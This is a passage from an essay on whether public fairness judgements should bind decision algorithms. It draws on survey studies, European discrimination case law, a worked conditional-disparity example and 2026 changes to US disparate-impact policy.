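X wins when all five are open, but Y wins when U and V are closed, even though neither U nor V could have won. The food algorithm considers only organisations that are open and can take the donation, so its list keeps changing. An averaged model doesn't have this problem, because each option's score is the same whatever else is on the list. A developer may therefore have to choose between a vote that depends on irrelevant options and an average that gives minorities less than their share.

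When people vote on fairness measures, the options usually come from experts. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people wrote their own criteria for a credit-rating model. Some adapted or combined existing measures, and others invented new ones. Participants also wanted rules about the process, such as excluding a feature or limiting its importance. They could not have voted for these rules on a ballot that listed only measures of outcomes.

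## Whether a fairness judgement should bind an algorithm

A program can turn people's judgements into a list of permitted features, a learned constraint or a vote. Whether a bank, court or hospital should have to follow the result is a moral and legal question that surveys alone cannot settle.

### The case for encoding

A tool often cannot satisfy competing formal definitions of fairness at once, so Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, call it "challenging but crucial" to find out what stakeholders prefer. Bian and You add that self-consistent equations cannot solve a real problem if researchers ignore what the equations mean for society.

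People affected by an algorithm's decisions have a claim to be heard in choosing the notion of fairness it follows. Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, describe this claim in public health insurance, where officials decide which treatments to fund with money that members have to pay in. Those decisions should arguably reflect the members' preferences. Defendants are even less able than these members to go elsewhere. Jung and colleagues add a practical reason to ask people what they think is fair. The right notion of fairness may be too complex for any simple formula, in which case developers can learn it only by asking. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (2020) likewise proposes engineering systems around their users' preferences.

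Even if nobody asks people what they judge to be fair, someone still has to decide. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) warn that developers may set the limit of acceptable inequality by default, without democratic legitimacy. Such choices are also hard to see. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that the moral assumptions behind both fairness measures and legal reasoning often remain implicit.

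This comparison is the strongest part of the case, because many objections to surveys also apply to engineers. A developer who allows error rates to differ by five percentage points is also expressing an opinion, usually without testing whether they would choose the same number a month later. But the argument shows only that engineers should not decide alone and without telling anyone. Wachter and colleagues also worry about developers making these decisions, but conclude that judges should make them, not the public.

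### Popular judgements can be unjust

A decision can be unfair even if most people approve of it. Srivastava and colleagues start from the premise that a fairness measure should match the public's sense of justice, which is hard to accept where the public is prejudiced, as it is against Roma in parts of Europe.

Encoding people's answers can produce an unjust rule even when nobody would call the answers prejudiced. Suppose people say that a year with a certain disability is worth 0.8 of a year in full health, and a hospital's program maximises the total. Ten more years of life then count as 8 for a disabled patient and 10 for a patient in full health. The respondents compared health states, but the program uses their answers to decide whom to save, which they were not asked about. Rogowski and John note that many people who regard a disability as a loss of health would still reject giving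 a disabled person's life a lower value.

Asking only the people whom a decision disadvantages doesn't solve the problem, because people who have long been worse off may adapt to their situation and stop demanding what they are justly entitled to.

One reply is to correct judgements before using them. The economist John Harsanyi held that we should count only the preferences a person would have after learning the relevant facts, thinking carefully and reaching a suitable state of mind. This can remove mistakes, such as the false belief that some feature predicts reoffending. But somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and when a person has thought enough, and those decisions can steer the result. Rogowski and John also doubt that anyone could measure such hypothetical preferences, or that funders would pay for the attempt. A well-informed person who has thought hard can still be prejudiced,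 so even corrected judgements need limits that a majority cannot vote to remove.

### A better impression of the same decision

An organisation can raise perceived fairness without changing any decisions, for instance by giving explanations that look relevant. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why this may work, in which people judge a system against their own mental model of how it operates, and that model may be incomplete or wrong. People who lack the time or motivation to study the available information rely on superficial cues and simple rules of thumb. A rejected applicant in a hurry might conclude that the process was fair because the letter was courteous and carried a familiar bank's logo.

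Lindermayr and colleagues therefore require a fair system to meet two conditions. Auditors must be able to verify its formal properties at every stage, and the people subject to its decisions must judge it fair. A company that failed an audit because of unequal error rates could then no longer make up for it by sending better letters.

The two conditions leave some hard cases open. If people reject a hiring tool because they wrongly believe it uses race, the company should correct the belief rather than change the tool. The researchers want judgements to be informed and "well-calibrated", but they have not yet said how to measure this. Their first condition also leaves the choice of formal measure open. They see an affinity between distributive justice and demographic parity, but they also say distributive justice can mean allocation by equity or need as well as equality, and equity can justify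 unequal rates between groups. The framework is at an early theoretical stage, with interviews and experiments still to come.

This objection is strongest against ratings of a finished system, because the organisation being assessed controls what people see. It is weaker against judgements that an independent body collects before the system is built, for example about whether a court may use the arrests of a defendant's friends.

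### Judgements without stakes

Most of the judgements in this field come from short stories about strangers. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* sets out to measure people's preferences about crowdworkers' pay in hypothetical and real versions of the same situation. It argues that once researchers know the size of the gap between the two, they can use surveys to predict what people would prefer in practice. That would work only if the gap were similar across decisions, and a gap measured with small payments may be of little use for predicting preferences about bail.

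People can also misjudge how a decision would affect the person concerned. Rogowski and John give the example of respondents who have to imagine being deaf or paralysed, and who may be wrong about how well they would adapt. Someone who has never been in jail may similarly misjudge what a week there does to a person's job and family. People also often change their answers about close cases from one occasion to the next.

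Vignettes can be defended on the grounds that distance from a decision can help people judge its fairness. Rogowski and John observe that a person can say that one policy would be better for them but that another is fairer. The Mechanical Turk workers who had just failed a test apparently found this distinction difficult. Respondents with nothing at stake could still learn what a decision involves from people who have been through it.

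### How European courts judge discrimination

Courts already decide which inequalities are acceptable, and they do so without a formula. European law distinguishes direct discrimination, in which a rule refers to a protected characteristic such as sex, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Wachter and colleagues reviewed how the European Court of Justice and national courts decide the indirect cases. A court has to settle several questions, and the answers depend on the facts:

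- Whom does the rule affect? If a company faces a claim over its hiring algorithm, the group could be everyone who might have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only qualified applicants.
- With whom should the court compare them? Judges have had to decide whether part-time workers are comparable to full-time workers, and civil partners to married couples.
- How large must the disadvantage be? In one case the court found discrimination where 80% of the people affected were women. In another, an adviser to the court thought that 60% would probably be too few. A smaller gap may be enough if it has lasted for years.
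- What counts as evidence? Courts accept statistics, but often prefer common sense or well-known facts.
- Can the defendant justify the rule?

Courts do not always answer consistently. In a case about a Danish lender that demanded extra identification from some customers, the European Court of Justice refused to treat country of birth as a sign of ethnicity. A Swedish court accepted that a language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, but found the requirement justified.

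Wachter and colleagues conclude that fairness "cannot and arguably should not be automated". They regard the courts' flexibility as intentional and valuable, because a fixed threshold would take decisions about a particular case away from the judge and give them to whoever wrote the code. They also admit that flexibility has drawbacks, since a company can test its system with whichever measure makes it look best, and people whom an algorithm rejects may never find out that they were treated differently.

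Their remedy is a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted, among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to a bank for loans, and the bank rejects 60% of applications for large loans and 20% for small ones, regardless of sex.

| | Women rejected | Men rejected | Women's share of the rejected | Women's share of the accepted |
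|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loans (150 women, 50 men) | 90 | 30 | 75% | 75% |
| Small loans (50 women, 150 men) | 10 | 30 | 25% | 25% |
| All loans | 100 | 60 | 62.5% | 41.7% |

Overall, women make up a far larger share of rejected applicants than of accepted ones, but the disparity disappears when the comparison accounts for loan size. The court must decide whether the comparison should account for loan size, and it can't settle this from the statistic. Surveys of which features people consider relevant might help a judge decide. But a survey would be only one piece of evidence, since a company does not escape liability by showing that most people approve of its rule.

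### What the law forbids whatever people think

Some rules are illegal however many people support them. In the *Feryn* case, a Belgian firm's director had said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants because its customers were reluctant to let them into their homes. The European Court of Justice held that such a statement was discriminatory, and the customers' opinion was no defence. Wachter and colleagues note that the court did not require proof that anyone had lost out on a job.

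US law likewise forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In one of the bail surveys, more than half of the respondents accepted the use of gender if it made predictions more accurate. But a lender that charged women more would break the law even if a similar majority approved.

The position on disparate impact, the closest US equivalent of indirect discrimination, changed quickly in 2026. The Supreme Court established in 1971 that employers could be liable for practices that disproportionately exclude minority candidates, whatever the intention, and Congress later wrote this into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.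 Several agencies have since gone further:

- In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules with effect from 21 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.
- In education, the federal department now treats school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
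- In consumer protection, the Federal Trade Commission has ended its enforcement of disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports.
- In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, declared on 9 June that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was reading Title VII in an unconstitutional way. The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw its guidelines to the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

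Disparate impact remains part of US law. The June opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still face liability under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The legal news site Mondaq reports that liability also remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes a pending lawsuit to overturn the credit rule.

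A developer who wants to encode public opinion may therefore face legal risk whether or not they do so. Suppose a survey finds that most people want equal hiring rates for every race. An employer who sets a different cut-off score for each race to achieve this treats applicants differently because of race, but one who uses a single cut-off may get unequal rates and face a disparate impact claim. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites Justice Antonin Scalia's prediction of a "war between disparate impact and equal protection". The Justice Department now takes the equal protection side, saying that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race.

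The credit rule also shows that a legal standard can change despite public objections. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. People who comment on a regulation are not a representative sample, so this doesn't establish that most Americans disagreed.

States are taking a different approach by giving rights to individuals. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which replaces one that never took effect, comes into force on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, describes its requirements in fields such as lending, jobs, housing and health care. Organisations must tell people that they use such technology. Anyone who receives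 an unfavourable decision must get a plain explanation within 30 days, and can have wrong data corrected and ask for a meaningful human review. These rights let people contest their own decisions, but give the public no say in which fairness measure the system follows. Individuals cannot sue under the law, so its effect will depend on enforcement by the state's attorney general.

### Agreement instead of an average

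Rogowski and John propose treating people's preferences as fairness judgements and using them to look for principles to which everyone concerned could agree. The judgements' authority would then not rest on their popularity. They offer this as an alternative after reviewing the reasons health economists give for using preferences. If preferences only predict choices, they offer no guidance about what to fund. If the aim is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, prejudiced ones count too. If the aim is to maximise health or happiness, somebody must first decide how to measure it.

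On this view an average has no special standing, since it may describe a standard that no respondent holds. Rogowski and John recommend starting with a group of policy makers, patients, doctors, members of the public and experts, who discuss which criteria should count and how much. The group's conclusions are then checked against a survey of the population. For a credit model, the group might conclude that the limit on differences in approval rates should be between three and seven percentage points. If at least two thirds of people surveyed name a limit in that range, the group can claim wide support. Otherwise, it has to justify its disagreement with the survey or reconsider. The survey guards against one confident member dominating the group's conclusions, and small minorities that would disappear in a survey can be heard in the discussion.

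The proposal concerns health insurance, and nobody has yet shown that it produces the intended agreement. It predicts that agreement is more likely when everyone faces a similar risk, as with common diseases, and less likely the more a rule disadvantages particular groups. This makes it a better fit for screening all card payments for fraud than for bail decisions, where the burden falls mainly on people the police arrest. The proposal also concedes that people in a weak position may consent to a bad arrangement because the alternative is worse.

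### Four degrees of authority

"Encoding" covers several practices, and the arguments bear on them differently. What separates them is how much can happen before anyone reconsiders the judgement.

| Use | Example | Who can set the judgement aside |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Many people object to a feature, so the court investigates it | Whoever investigates |
| Advice to designers | Interviews with borrowers influence which model a bank builds | The designers |
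| Limit set by an accountable body | A regulator consults the public, then bans a feature or caps a difference in error rates | The regulator, a court or the legislature |
| Automatic rule | A program applies a vote or learned standard to each case | Nobody, until someone changes the program |

Treating a bad fairness rating as a warning sign and starting an inquiry needs very little justification. If the objection turns out to rest on prejudice or a misunderstanding, the organisation has lost only what it spent on the inquiry. The main danger is a false sense of security. Polite letters can keep complaints low even when decisions are unfair, so a good rating doesn't justify skipping an audit.

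Treating people's fairness judgements as advice satisfies their claim to be heard and lets designers discount answers that are confused or unlawful. It does less to stop engineers from making choices about fairness without stating them, because designers can also ignore advice they dislike. To address that, designers would have to publish what people told them and why they departed from it.

A limit set by an accountable body answers that worry better, because people can challenge the body in court or vote out those who appointed it. It also fits what Wachter and colleagues want, provided that judges can still examine particular cases. Jung and colleagues' method could support it technically, since it can combine people's constraints with statistical ones. A regulator could set a maximum difference in error rates and let people's judgements about pairs of cases add requirements. As long as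 the developer enforces the maximum strictly, those judgements can only tighten the rule. However, accountability doesn't guarantee good limits, and the US agencies took only a few months to reverse a decades-old standard.

All the objections apply fully to an automatic rule. It repeats a prejudiced or careless answer in each new case, it applies judgements about imaginary people to real people, and it can decide against the same minority every time. Consistency is a reason to prefer an automatic rule to the other three uses, but the arguments about conflicting criteria and the right to be heard are not. Rogowski and John warn that committees without agreed criteria fall back on intuition and political circumstances, so that similar patients get different treatment. But their own framework allows for exceptions, and a regulator's limit can provide much of the same consistency.

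The case for automation is strongest where the law permits every option, the people affected face similar risks, and something has to break a tie, as in the proposal for kidney exchanges. Even there, a hospital board could adopt the tie-breaker openly and review it each year, so that an accountable body sets the limit. From January, applicants in Colorado who lose out on a loan or a job can ask for a human to review the decision, so those decisions cannot be left to a rule with no way to reconsider its results.
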